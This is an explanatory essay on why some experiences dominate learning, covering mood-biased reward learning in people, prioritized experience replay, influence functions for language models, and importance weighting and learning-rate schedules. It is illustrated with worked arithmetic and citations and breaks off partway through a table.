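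Eldar and Niv simulated a learner with an f of 1.2 that starts out expecting nothing and repeatedly receives a reward of 10. Its expectation and its running average of errors both move a tenth of the way at each step. The first reward produces an error of 10, which lifts mood to 0.76, so the second feels like 11.5. While good surprises continue, expectation climbs towards these inflated rewards and passes 10. The surprises then fade, mood returns to normal, and a reward of 10 is now disappointing. Mood falls, rewards feel smaller than they are, and expectation sinks until a reward of 10 is a pleasant surprise again. Expectation and mood kept swinging, although the reward never changed. With an f of 1, expectation settled at 10.

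The evidence for this loop in people is mixed. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* (2020) repeated the wheel of fortune experiment and again found that the best-fitting model was one in which mood scales the felt reward. Antidepressants that act on serotonin strengthened the effect of a good mood. In *Misperceiving Momentum* (2024), Moningka and Mason scanned 21 people with bipolar disorder and 21 without it during a roulette game. Activity in the striatum, a brain region that responds to reward prediction errors, tracked the mood-biased errors only in the bipolar group, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.075).

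Two other studies give less support. In *What is in the feedback?* (2015), people the experimenters had made sad learned no worse than happy or neutral ones, perhaps because sadness involves little arousal. *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* (2025) linked unstable moods to more random choices but found no clear change in sensitivity to losses. No laboratory study has followed a whole mood cycle, which takes months in real life.

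### Extreme outcomes in memory

People who choose from experience rely on memory, and they remember the best and worst outcomes especially well. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, an early demonstration by Ludvig and Spetch (2011), participants learned from experience about gambles with two equally likely outcomes. They took more risks for gains than for losses, the opposite of what people do when they read the odds. This is consistent with people overweighting extremes in memory, which would draw them to the gamble with the largest gain and make them afraid of the one with the largest loss.

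But extreme events are often rare, and rarity has the opposite effect. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, separated the two effects. One group chose between losing 4 points for certain and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 points and otherwise no loss. The average loss is the same, so a person who weighted every outcome by its frequency would have no reason to prefer either. People took the gamble 79 per cent of the time, as if they had largely forgotten the 40-point losses.

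People still neglected the rare outcome when it was the worst possible one, but less so. A second group chose between a certain gain of 36 points and a gamble that usually gave 40 but gave 0 one time in ten. The rare outcome was again the bad one, but 0 was not the worst possible outcome in this game because other options led to losses. People took this gamble 91 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more often than when the rare outcome was also the worst possible.

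The pattern can be explained by a simple model in which people recall three past outcomes at random before choosing. An event that happens one time in ten will be absent from that sample 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). Mason and colleagues matched the choices better by making extreme outcomes slightly more likely to be recalled. Even so, rare and extreme events in these games influenced choices less than their frequency warranted. Mild losses of points may be a poor guide to the effects of car crashes or assaults, but the result is evidence against a general rule that rare shocks dominate people's choices.

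Early extremes may have a more lasting effect. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026), 372 people learned about doors that paid between 20 and 80 points. They took risks 22 percentage points more often when a gamble included the best outcome, 80, than when it included the worst, 20. For one group, an extra door paid 5 or 95 points during the first half of the session, so 20 and 80 were not the extremes. At the end of the session, long after that door was gone, this group's gap was only 10 percentage points. The same door had no effect when it appeared in the second half.

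The overall comparison of the three groups was not significant (p = 0.12), and the planned comparisons were significant only as one-sided tests. In two further experiments by Ludvig and colleagues, early runs of good or bad luck had no lasting effect once the odds evened out. Early experience may therefore fix what people count as a high or low outcome, while they keep revising their estimates of how often each occurs.

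### Fear that returns and memories that replay

Therapists treat phobias by exposing people to what they fear in safe conditions. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, each safe encounter produces a prediction error that should reduce the fear, and enough of them should remove it. Yet fear sometimes returns after successful treatment. The usual explanation, given by Yamamori and Robinson, is that people learn a new association with safety that competes with the old one but leaves it intact. An experience can therefore have a lasting effect without being heavily weighted, because later evidence doesn't change the belief it formed.

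In one experiment, fear was more likely to return in people who tended to form a separate safety association. In rats, a gradual change from danger to safety altered the original memory more than a sudden change did, and made later fear less likely. But people with PTSD who relive their traumas more seem less likely to form separate safety associations, so these associations can't fully explain why fear returns.

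Replay is a different way for memory to add weight. After an event, and often during rest, the brain can reactivate the sequence of activity that accompanied it. The neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that brains choose memories for replay by their usefulness. As *Exploring replay* (2025) explains the theory, a replay is useful only if it changes what the animal will do. Its priority is the product of two quantities:

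priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect from changing its behaviour in a given place, and need is how often it expects to be there in future. A startling event with a gain of 5 in a place with a need of 0.1 has a priority of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A minor discovery with a gain of 1 on a daily route, where need is 0.8, has a priority of 0.8, so it comes first. Surprise often raises gain, but a surprise that changes no decision has no gain.

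The theory predicts that animals mostly replay routes backwards after an unexpected reward, which passes information about the reward to the places that led there, and forwards before they set out. *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations of previous navigation sequences* (2019) credits the theory with explaining a wide variety of recordings and behaviour. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After the outcome, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, apparently to preserve the memory of them. This later replay works against dominance because it gives extra learning to neglected experiences.

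Psychologists have also long held that emotional arousal strengthens consolidation, the process that stabilises a memory in the hours and days after an event. The gambling experiments couldn't test this because each ended within a single session.

### When unequal weighting helps

A strong reaction to an event is useful if its trigger also predicts what will matter later. Eldar and colleagues illustrate this with an animal that feeds on fruit trees. When rain or sunshine makes fruit plentiful everywhere, several trees in a row exceed the animal's expectations. Its mood improves, each fruit seems better than it is, and its expectations rise faster than if it learned about each tree separately. The same bias helps in spring, when an increase in fruit today means a further increase tomorrow.

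The wheel of fortune broke this connection, because a win of $7 carried no information about the slot machines but still changed some people's preferences as if they were in a period of good luck. Mood also does harm if it lasts after expectations have caught up with events, because the learner then corrects for a trend that has ended.

Similar reasoning applies to the other routes. A person with limited memory has good reason to keep the best and worst outcomes easy to recall, since they matter most when they recur, and fast learning from danger can save a life. But these tendencies can do harm when circumstances change. A learning rate that jumps after each bad surprise may help a soldier in a war zone, where one attack often signals another, but exhaust the same person as a veteran in a quiet town.

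### What carries over to a network without emotions

The mathematics of uneven learning rates applies directly to artificial networks. Doubling the learning rate for one event has the same effect on that update as giving the example a weight of 2, whether dopamine or code changes the rate. Using separate rates for good and bad outcomes also weights examples, according to the sign of the error. Replay amounts to training on extra copies of an example, and engineers can program it into an agent.

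Mood works differently because it changes the target. A learner that receives a series of rewards of 10 can't come to expect 11 by weighting them unevenly, since a weighted average stays within the range of its inputs, but it can if its mood inflates the rewards. The counterpart in a network is a wrong label or a distorted reward score, which weighting every example equally would not correct. Designers sometimes distort rewards on purpose. *The pursuit of happiness* (2022) simulated agents whose reward depended partly on comparisons with their expectations. These agents learned faster in many environments, but the values they assigned to situations could end up far from the true ones.

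These biological mechanisms do not automatically carry over to neural networks. An ordinary network has no arousal that marks an example as important, and no process that strengthens the example's trace overnight. After training on an example, the network keeps only the resulting change to its parameters, which later updates can reverse.

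## What it means for some experiences to dominate

An experience dominates to the extent that it changes the final result of training, so a large update does not make an experience dominant if later updates reverse it. For a learner that estimates a single number, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of this effect. For a network with billions of parameters, researchers have to retrain it without the experience or estimate the result of doing so.

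### How unequal rates move the end point

Suppose an option pays 100 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise pays nothing, so its average payoff is 1. A learner keeps an estimate, Q, of the option's value and updates it after every outcome. If the updates are small, Q drifts until the upward and downward updates balance, so that the average update is zero, and then stays close to that point.

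The prediction error is 100 − Q after a win and −Q after a blank. With a constant learning rate, each update to Q is proportional to this error. If the rate also grows with the current error, the balance between wins and blanks depends on a higher power of the errors.

| Learning rate | Balance of upward and downward pushes | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.01 × (100 − Q) = 0.99 × Q | 1 |
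| Proportional to the present error | 0.01 × (100 − Q)² = 0.99 × Q² | 9.13 |
| Proportional to the square of the present error | 0.01 × (100 − Q)³ = 0.99 × Q³ | 17.8 |

With a constant learning rate, Q settles at the mean. When the rate is proportional to the error, taking square roots gives 100 − Q = 9.95 × Q, so the learner values the option at nine times its worth. The last row shows the cubic model of human learning, where taking cube roots gives 100 − Q = 4.63 × Q. Steeper rules bring Q closer to 50, the midpoint between the two outcomes. At that limit, one win counts for as much as 99 blanks, so the learner in effect ignores how often each outcome occurs.

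A learner can also err in the opposite direction. If every step is the same size regardless of the error, only the number of upward and downward steps matters. Blanks occur 99 times out of 100 and push Q down, so Q falls to 0, the median outcome.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that chooses between two answers, A and B. The pull on B's score is 1 − p when a training example contains B and −p when it contains A, where p is the probability the model gave B. These are the errors from the gamble divided by 100. If 1 per cent of the examples contain B, ordinary training settles at a probability of 1 per cent for B, but training that weighted each example in proportion to the size of its error would settle at 9.1 per cent. If A and B express different values, such as helping with a doubtful request and refusing it, the weighting would change a learned value even though the data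 stayed the same.

Separate rates for good and bad outcomes also move the end point. Take a fair bet that wins or loses 10, and a learner whose rate is twice as high after losses:

0.5 × (10 − Q) = 0.5 × 2 × (10 + Q)

This gives Q = −3.33, so the learner would pay to avoid a bet with an average payoff of zero. If one rate is 30 per cent of the other, as in some experiments on people, the estimate is 5.4 away from the true value of 0.

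### Rates that depend on past surprise

Under the hybrid Pearce-Hall rule, the learner sets the learning rate before each outcome arrives. In a stable world, a win is therefore no more likely when the rate is high than when it is low. Whatever the rate is, the average update is the rate multiplied by 1 − Q, so the balance point stays at 1.

Suppose the rate is normally 0.01 but rises to 0.1 for one play after each win. A win moves Q from 1 to 1.99. The next outcome is almost certainly a blank, which lowers Q to 1.79 at the higher rate, rather than to 1.97 at the normal one, so the higher rate makes the learner forget the win sooner. If the higher rate applied to the win itself instead, Q would jump to 10.9, and in the long run it would settle at 9.17.

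The hybrid rule makes Q fluctuate more than a constant rate of the same average size would. In this example, the variance of Q around the balance point is about 1.4 times as large. The rule also gives too much weight to whatever happens just after a surprise. When the steps are large, Q can be somewhat off on average too, because the rate tends to be high when Q is high. By the same reasoning, the veterans with PTSD gave the latest surprise extra weight, and in a stable environment that habit alone should make their expectations fluctuate more, but not make them much more pessimistic.

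### Replaying surprising experiences

Many artificial agents that learn by reinforcement keep their experiences in a memory called a replay buffer and train on each one several times. Early versions drew from the buffer at random. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, made the agent replay surprising experiences more often. They measured surprise by the temporal-difference error, which compares the agent's estimate of a situation with the reward it then received plus its estimate of the situation that followed. The probability of replaying experience i is:

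P(i) = p(i)^α / (sum of p^α over the whole buffer)

The priority p(i) is the size of the error plus a tiny constant, which ensures that every experience can still be replayed. With α at 0, every experience has the same chance of being replayed, and with α at 1, the chance is proportional to the priority. If a buffer holds 100 plays of the gamble, one of them a win, and Q is 1, the win has an error of 99 and each blank an error of 1. With α at 1, the win accounts for half of all replays. With α at 0.6, the value that Schaul and colleagues used for this version, its share is about 14 per cent, against 1 per cent under random replay.

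This kind of dominance can be useful. When success is rare, an agent that replays past experiences at random spends most of its time on nearly identical failures. In a toy task built to have this problem, replaying experiences in a good order made learning exponentially faster. An agent that prioritized some experiences over others also beat one that replayed them at random in 41 of 49 Atari games.

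Schaul and colleagues recognised that prioritizing changes the solution the agent reaches, as well as its speed. Their remedy, importance sampling, multiplies each update by a weight that offsets the extra replays:

weight(i) = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

N is the number of experiences in the buffer. With β at 1, the weight exactly cancels the extra replays. In the example with α at 0.6, the agent replays the win about 16 times as often as any one blank but takes a step one-sixteenth the size each time. Many small steps are also safer than one big step in a network, because a gradient describes the loss accurately only near the current parameters. Schaul and colleagues raised β gradually from 0.4 to 1, reasoning that a bias does little harm early in training, when everything is changing anyway. Their design lets surprising experiences dominate at first, then gradually reduces their advantage until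 it disappears at the end of training.

### Unequal sampling as a change of loss

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved a general result behind these examples. Drawing examples unequally and following the gradient of one loss has the same average effect as drawing them equally and following the gradient of another. The two match if, for every example:

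gradient of new loss = (example's priority / average priority) × gradient of old loss

With squared error, each example pulls on the estimate in proportion to its error. If the algorithm also samples in proportion to the error, the average pull is proportional to the error squared, which is the gradient of a loss that cubes the error. This rule produced the estimate of 9.13 for the gamble. For squared error with prioritized replay in general, the equivalent loss raises the size of the error to the power 2 + α − αβ. At β = 1 the power is 2 and the estimate settles at the mean, while a power above 2 moves it towards outliers. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the power is 2.36 and the gamble's estimate settles at 3.3.

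The equivalence also shows how to prioritize without bias. A loss equal to the absolute error gives every example a gradient of the same size, so uniform sampling would lead the learner to the median. Sampling examples in proportion to their absolute error weights each gradient by that error, as a squared-error loss would, so the learner settles at the mean.

Fujimoto and colleagues used this to build a corrected form of prioritized replay and a modified loss that gives random replay the same average gradient. The two performed similarly on simulated robot tasks. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, the modified loss averaged 8,266, compared with 6,438 for the original algorithm and 5,629 for the original algorithm with ordinary prioritized replay added. The choice of samples mattered more on Atari games. The corrected replay beat ordinary prioritized replay in nine of ten games,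 but the modified loss did worse than ordinary prioritized replay in six. Methods with the same average gradient can still learn at different speeds because the noise in their individual updates can differ.

The theorem means that choosing a loss also determines how much weight each example gets. Many agents use the Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error but limits how much large ones can change the estimate. In *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) calculated its effect on the same gamble. With the cap at 1, the win can't move Q more than an error of 1 would, and Q settles at about 0.01. A developer who caps errors to keep training stable may therefore remove almost all of a rare experience's influence without intending to.

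### When surprise is noise

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also let agents choose between this gamble, which is worth only 1, and a certain payment of 2. According to the formula for the equivalent loss, a prioritized agent with α at 0.6 should overvalue the gamble at 3.3 when β is 0.4, and should come to prefer the certain payment once β passes about 0.7. The results fit this prediction. Averaged over training, the prioritized agent chose correctly in 61 per cent of tests and the random-replay agent in 98 per cent, but both chose correctly by the end. When the researchers held β at 1 from the start, the gap largely closed.

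The preference for the gamble is about the simplest case of unequal weights distorting a learned value. It disappeared when the correction took full effect, but it persists if the correction stays partial.

The paper's remedy treats situations and outcomes differently. An agent may have good reason to spend more time on some situations than on others, but replaying the surprising outcomes of a situation more often makes them seem more likely than they are. The new method uses priorities to choose a situation and an action, then picks one of the stored outcomes for that pair at random.

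The researchers tried the method on five simplified Atari games with altered rewards. During training, each positive reward had a 2 per cent chance of being 30 points lower and was otherwise about 0.6 points higher, which left the average reward unchanged. They tested the agents with the normal rewards. In Freeway, the average score over training was 49.1 with random replay, 1.8 with prioritized replay and 38.6 with the new method. In Space Invaders, the scores were 73.9, 19.6 and 75.6. Prioritized replay was competitive only in Breakout.

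These results are good evidence that rare events can ruin an agent's behaviour through their weight alone, because the average reward never changed. The researchers chose the learning rates on the ordinary games and kept them for the altered ones, so retuning them might have reduced the harm. They measured skill at a game, but an agent that avoids rewarding actions because of a few exaggerated losses has something like a distorted preference.

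Another approach is to change what counts as a priority. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, point out that noisy outcomes keep producing large errors even after the agent's estimate is correct. Their priority is:

½ × log(1 + reducible uncertainty / noise)

If the reducible uncertainty is 1, the priority is 0.35 when the noise is 1 but only 0.06 when the noise is 8. The Kalman rate also falls as noise rises. The agent estimates both quantities by training ten predictors together. It estimates the reducible uncertainty from how much the predictors disagree and how far they are from the target, and the noise from the spread of outcomes they predict on average.

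In a test with five options that had the same average reward of 2 but differed in noise, ordinary prioritized replay kept replaying the noisiest option, and its estimates were less accurate. On 57 Atari games, the new priority gave a higher median score than an otherwise identical ensemble that prioritized by error, although Carrasco-Davis and colleagues trained each agent only three times per game.

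Errors can also be misleading when the agent's own estimates are wrong. In a board game, the agent judges an early position by the positions it expects to follow, so if it misjudges the endgame, its errors for early positions can be misleading too. Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer (2025), in *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay*, multiply each error by its reliability, defined as 1 minus the share of the episode's total error that comes later. If three successive moves have errors of 2, 1 and 1, their reliabilities are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The last move then gets the same priority as the first, although its error is half as large. On ten Atari games, the median peak score was 23 per cent higher than with ordinary prioritized replay.

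Researchers have only recently applied prioritized replay to language models. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on tasks such as web-style search, puzzles and competition mathematics. They prioritized each attempt by the size of its reward. On all seven main tasks, adding this kind of replay led to lower peak performance than training only on fresh attempts. On the search task, success fell from 51 to 34 per cent. Their explanation is that a language model changes so fast in training that old attempts with large rewards keep dominating replay after they stop being useful.

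When Ma and colleagues made priorities fade with age, halving about every 350 updates, success on the search task rose to 74 per cent. They did not test a version that replayed old attempts with equal probability, so some of the damage may come from training on outdated attempts, regardless of how the algorithm weights them. The results measure task success and don't show whether the model's values changed.

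### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Dominance is about influence, which is much harder to measure than example weight, surprise or gradient size. These three measures are unreliable substitutes for influence because they can rank the same examples differently. Consider a small network whose output is w × x, where x is the input and w its only parameter. With squared error, the size of the gradient is the size of the error multiplied by x. An example with an error of 5 and an input of 1 has a gradient of size 5. An example with an error of 1 and an input of 10 has a gradient of size 10, so it changes w more despite being less surprising. Giving the more surprising example a weight of 3 would raise its contribution to 15 without making it any more surprising.

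We can infer little about an example's effect from the size of its gradient unless we also know the gradient's direction. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 examples have gradients of size 1 and the other ten have gradients of size 50. The ten are 1 per cent of the examples but supply about 34 per cent of the total size (500 out of 1,490). If five of them point one way and five point exactly the opposite way, they contribute nothing to the average update. If all ten point the same way and the other 990 point in random directions, the 990 mostly cancel one another. The sum of the 990 then has a length of about 31 (the square root of 990), compared with 500 for the ten, so the ten determine almost the whole update.

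All of this describes a single training step, but an example's influence is its effect on the finished model. To measure it directly, a researcher trains one model on all the data and another without that example, then compares them. The one-parameter network described earlier, with targets of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5, settles at their mean, 0.75. Without the last target it settles at 0.5, so the influence of that target is 0.25. In a larger model, the researcher can compare any output, such as the probability of a particular answer. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the data, so the researcher has to train several models of each kind before attributing a small difference to the missing example.

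### Estimating influence without retraining

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every example. Influence functions, a method that researchers borrowed from robust statistics, avoid this by asking a smaller question. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, they estimate how the parameters would respond to an infinitesimal increase in an example's weight. Extending that response in a straight line to the point where the weight reaches zero gives an estimate of what removal would do:

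change in parameters ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the example

N is the number of examples and H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvature of the loss. The formula divides by the curvature because the same pull moves a parameter further where the loss curves less. In the one-parameter network, H is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the last target at the end point is 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75. The formula predicts a change of −0.75/4, or about −0.19, while the true change is −0.25. The error is this large because the formula assumes a small change, and removing this example removes a quarter of the data. With a thousand examples, the formula would be almost exact for this network.

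Large networks add more problems. With a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and columns, which is too large to compute in full. The formula also assumes that training has finished at a minimum of the loss and that a slightly different data set would lead to a nearby minimum. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the main ways around these problems, including approximating H, compressing the gradients, following the course of training, and retraining on random subsets of the data.

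TracIn, a method from 2020, follows the course of training. When SGD takes a step on a training example, the parameters move by the learning rate times that example's gradient. The loss on some other case of interest, the query, then falls by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. The dot product multiplies the gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results, so it is large when both call for similar changes. TracIn adds up these effects over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

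score = sum over checkpoints of learning rate × (example's gradient · query's gradient)

If the learning rate is 0.1 at an early checkpoint and 0.01 at a later one, and the gradient dot products are 2 and 5, the score is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The early checkpoint contributes most of the score, although the gradients were less similar there.

TracIn's formula includes the learning rate, but it measures only the immediate effect of each step. The learner in the earlier example averages a hundred outcomes by using rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. All the outcomes end up with equal weight, but TracIn's learning-rate factor is a hundred times as large for the first outcome as for the last. Measuring an outcome's influence on the finished model requires following the change it caused through all the later updates.

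### Accounting for Adam

TracIn also assumes that training uses SGD. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, which sets a separate step size for each parameter from its past gradients. Suppose one parameter usually has gradients of about 10 and another about 0.1. Example A has a gradient of 10 on the first parameter only, and example B has a gradient of 0.1 on the second only. If the query has a gradient of 1 on both, the plain dot product is 10 for A and 0.1 for B. Adam divides each gradient by the usual size for its parameter, so both examples move the model about equally, and the plain dot product overstates A's influence relative to B's by a factor of about 100.

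A method called LESS corrects for this by comparing the query with the update Adam would make instead of with the raw gradient. According to *OptiSelect* (2026), LESS was better than the SGD version at choosing examples for fine-tuning a model with Adam. *OptiSelect* also describes a study in which uncorrected scores tended to pick long examples with large gradients instead of influential ones. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a newer method, AdamW-influence, which also follows each change through the remaining steps of training.

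The correction can make a large difference. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) reports that estimates designed for Adam correlated almost perfectly with the true contributions of examples (R > 0.99), while estimates designed for SGD barely correlated with them (R of about 0.11). A list of "most influential" examples may therefore be nearly useless if the method that produced it was designed for a different optimizer.

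### Redundant examples, groups and cost

Measuring influence by leaving out one example at a time can miss dominance. Suppose a model learns a habit if it sees at least one of two near-identical examples. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each is assigned zero influence, but removing both prevents the habit. If the model instead needs both examples to learn the habit, removing either one prevents it, so adding their influences would count the same effect twice.

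Data Shapley handles such cases by averaging an example's contribution over many possible subsets of the data. For the redundant pair, whichever example comes first gets full credit and the other gets none, so each receives half on average. This divides the credit fairly, but only removing the two examples as a group reveals that they can replace each other.

Researchers check influence estimates in two main ways. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a test that retrains models on random subsets of the data and checks whether the estimates predict the outputs. Other tests check whether a method ranks examples known to support an answer, such as documents stating a fact, above the rest. These tests need less compute, but a relevant document may have little influence, particularly if many others state the same fact.

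Recent tests of influence functions on language models give mixed results. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares models trained with and without data that has a chosen property, which establishes that the model learned the property from that data. Influence functions then picked out examples that were relevant on average but did not always have the property. How well they did depended on the property, the size of the model and the version of the method. An example they picked that lacks the property could be a mistake by the method or could have had a real but indirect effect, and reading the example isn't enough to tell which.

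*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers reweighted or removed the training examples. The estimates are meant to predict the effect of removal, so this is a serious problem for using them as evidence of dominance.

Real retraining is still the better evidence, but it takes a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which examines how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check its estimates by retraining, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

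A direct test of dominance over values would also require retraining, though not once for every example. A researcher could retrain the model without a group suspected of having too much influence, such as the 1 per cent of examples with the largest gradients. Because removing any data may change behaviour a little, the result should be compared with models retrained without a random 1 per cent. If removing the suspected group changed the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points and removing a random group changed it by 0.5, the suspected examples would have about 20 times the influence expected from their number.

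## Which example weights last: reweighting, order and learning-rate schedules

An example can have a large weight throughout training and still make no difference to the finished model. The argument's fourth premise, that the effects of unequal weights last to the end of training, therefore needs its own evidence. Most of that evidence comes from image classifiers and from measurements of how well language models predict text. Researchers have only recently tested how long the effects of value-related text last.

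### Why developers weight examples

With n examples, the weighted loss is:

weighted loss = (1/n) × sum of (weight of example i × loss on example i)

The most common reason to reweight examples is that some classes are rare. If a data set has 990 pictures of cats and 10 of dogs, weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency gives a dog 99 times the weight of a cat, so the two classes contribute equally. Statisticians use the same formula, which they call importance weighting, when their sample differs from the population they care about. They weight each example by how much more common it is in the population than in the sample.

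Two other methods let the weights change during training. Focal loss gives harder examples more weight by multiplying the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model assigned to the right answer and γ is a constant. When γ is 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if p is 0.9 and 0.81 if p is 0.1. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) gives more weight to the group with the highest average loss. Suppose 90 per cent of the examples belong to a group with an average loss of 0.2, and the rest to a group with an average loss of 0.8. Ordinary training lowers the overall average, 0.26, whereas group DRO moves weight to the second group until its loss is no longer the highest.

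### Weights that fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting training examples unequally may have no lasting effect. They trained networks on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new pictures the networks classed as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the weights had no clear relation to that number.

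The differently weighted networks also mostly agreed about individual pictures. On average, 82 per cent of them chose the same label for a test picture, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. The 82 per cent figure comes from majority votes among nine networks, which tends to raise agreement, but it still suggests that the weights had little effect.

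A classifier with two parameters, a and b, shows why the effect fades. Suppose that examples of class A lie at x = 1 and examples of class B at x = −1. The classifier computes the score a × x + b and chooses A if the score is positive, so the boundary between the classes is at x = −b/a. An example's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero, which is a + b for class A and a − b for class B. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, falls almost exponentially as the margin grows. If class A has a weight of 9, the loss is roughly:

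loss = 9 × e^−(a + b) + e^−(a − b)

Let a and b start at zero and move by very small gradient steps. After a training time t (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), the margins are:

a + b = ln(1 + 18t)

a − b = ln(1 + 2t)

| Training time | Margin of A | Margin of B | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.1 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5.3 | −0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.7 | 14.5 | −0.07 |

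The boundary would stay at 0 without weights, but with them it starts near −0.8, which assigns most of the space between the classes to A, and then slowly moves back towards 0. The weight of 9 makes A's margin larger than the other class's by at most ln 9, or about 2.2. Both margins keep growing, because larger parameters lower the loss even after the classifier gets every example right, so this difference has less and less effect on where the boundary lies.

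Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for any data a linear classifier can separate, the weights change how fast training approaches the final boundary but not where that boundary lies. The boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. Giving an example a weight of 9 amounts to adding eight copies of it in the same place, which leaves the nearest examples where they were.

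Leaving examples out differs from reweighting them because it can remove the ones nearest the decision boundary. When Byrd and Lipton removed many of the pictures of one class, this had a lasting effect on the networks' choices that reweighting the remaining pictures did not correct. An example can therefore have a large influence even when its weight hardly matters.

### What keeps a weight in force

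The effect of the example weights fades because the parameters can grow without limit. L2 regularization prevents this by penalizing large parameters. If a penalty holds a at 2 in the example above, the best b is about 1.1 and the boundary stays at −0.55. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularization restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This is expected, because dropout doesn't penalize large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found it odd that the weights' effect should depend on the strength of an unrelated penalty.

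Another remedy is to change the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced the exponential tail of cross-entropy with one that falls more slowly, such as 1 divided by the margin. In the two-parameter example, the ratio of the margins then settles at the cube root of 9, about 2.1, and the boundary stays at −0.35 however long training lasts. In their tests on image data, accuracy was up to 9 per cent higher than with weighted cross-entropy. They also cite work showing that group DRO needs regularization for the same reason. Without regularization, it may protect the worst-off group only for a while.

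Weights also have a lasting effect when the model can't fit all the examples. If a training set contains the same request three times with answer A and once with answer B, ordinary training settles at a probability of 25 per cent for B. Giving the B example a weight of 3 raises this to 50 per cent, and further training doesn't reverse the change. Focal loss with γ at 2 raises it to about 40 per cent, because the rarer answer always has the lower probability. Xu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear classifiers, where the weights determine the solution on the part of the data the classifier can't separate.

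A developer can also stop training before the effect of the example weights fades. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare digits by step 150, but it began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183. When examples were weighted in inverse proportion to their digit's frequency, the network had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

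Their mathematical model explains the order: the network learns each distinction at a speed proportional to how strongly that distinction shows up in the training labels. When one class has 10 times as many examples as another, the strengths differ by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. Suitable example weights cancel this difference in speed but don't change the end point. With equal weights, the network therefore learns common experiences first, and some of that advantage remains if training stops early.

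### Which case applies to language models

Pretraining resembles the cases in which example weights have a lasting effect. Developers usually train on most of the text only once, and the same words continue differently in different documents, so no model can predict every continuation with certainty. Extra weight on a document should therefore shift the model's probabilities, at least until training on later text changes them.

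In theory, the effect of example weights could fade during fine-tuning, because the data sets are often small enough for a model to see each example several times and fit it almost perfectly. But developers usually stop after a few epochs, and many also use regularization, either of which could preserve the effect.

The closest direct evidence comes from Byrd and Lipton, who fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT classed as having the same meaning took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. Fine-tuning of ordinary length would therefore have ended while the weights still had a large effect. This result concerns a yes-or-no language task, so extending it to values is an inference, though a reasonable one.

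### Time as a weight

The learning rate usually rises from near zero during a warm-up phase, which keeps the first updates from being too large, and later decays to reduce noise in the final model. Two common schedules are cosine decay, in which the rate falls smoothly after warm-up, and warmup-stable-decay, in which it stays at its peak and then drops near the end. Because the rate multiplies every gradient, *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the schedule as an implicit weight on each example.

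What happens after an example matters too. Many training algorithms use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so the traces of old updates fade. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, give a formula that combines the two effects:

share of step i = r(i) × product of (1 − r(j)) over all later steps j

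Here r is the learning rate multiplied by the strength of weight decay. The table applies the formula to a five-step run. Real runs have far more steps, and their values of r are thousands of times smaller.

| Step | Phase | r | Share of the final parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
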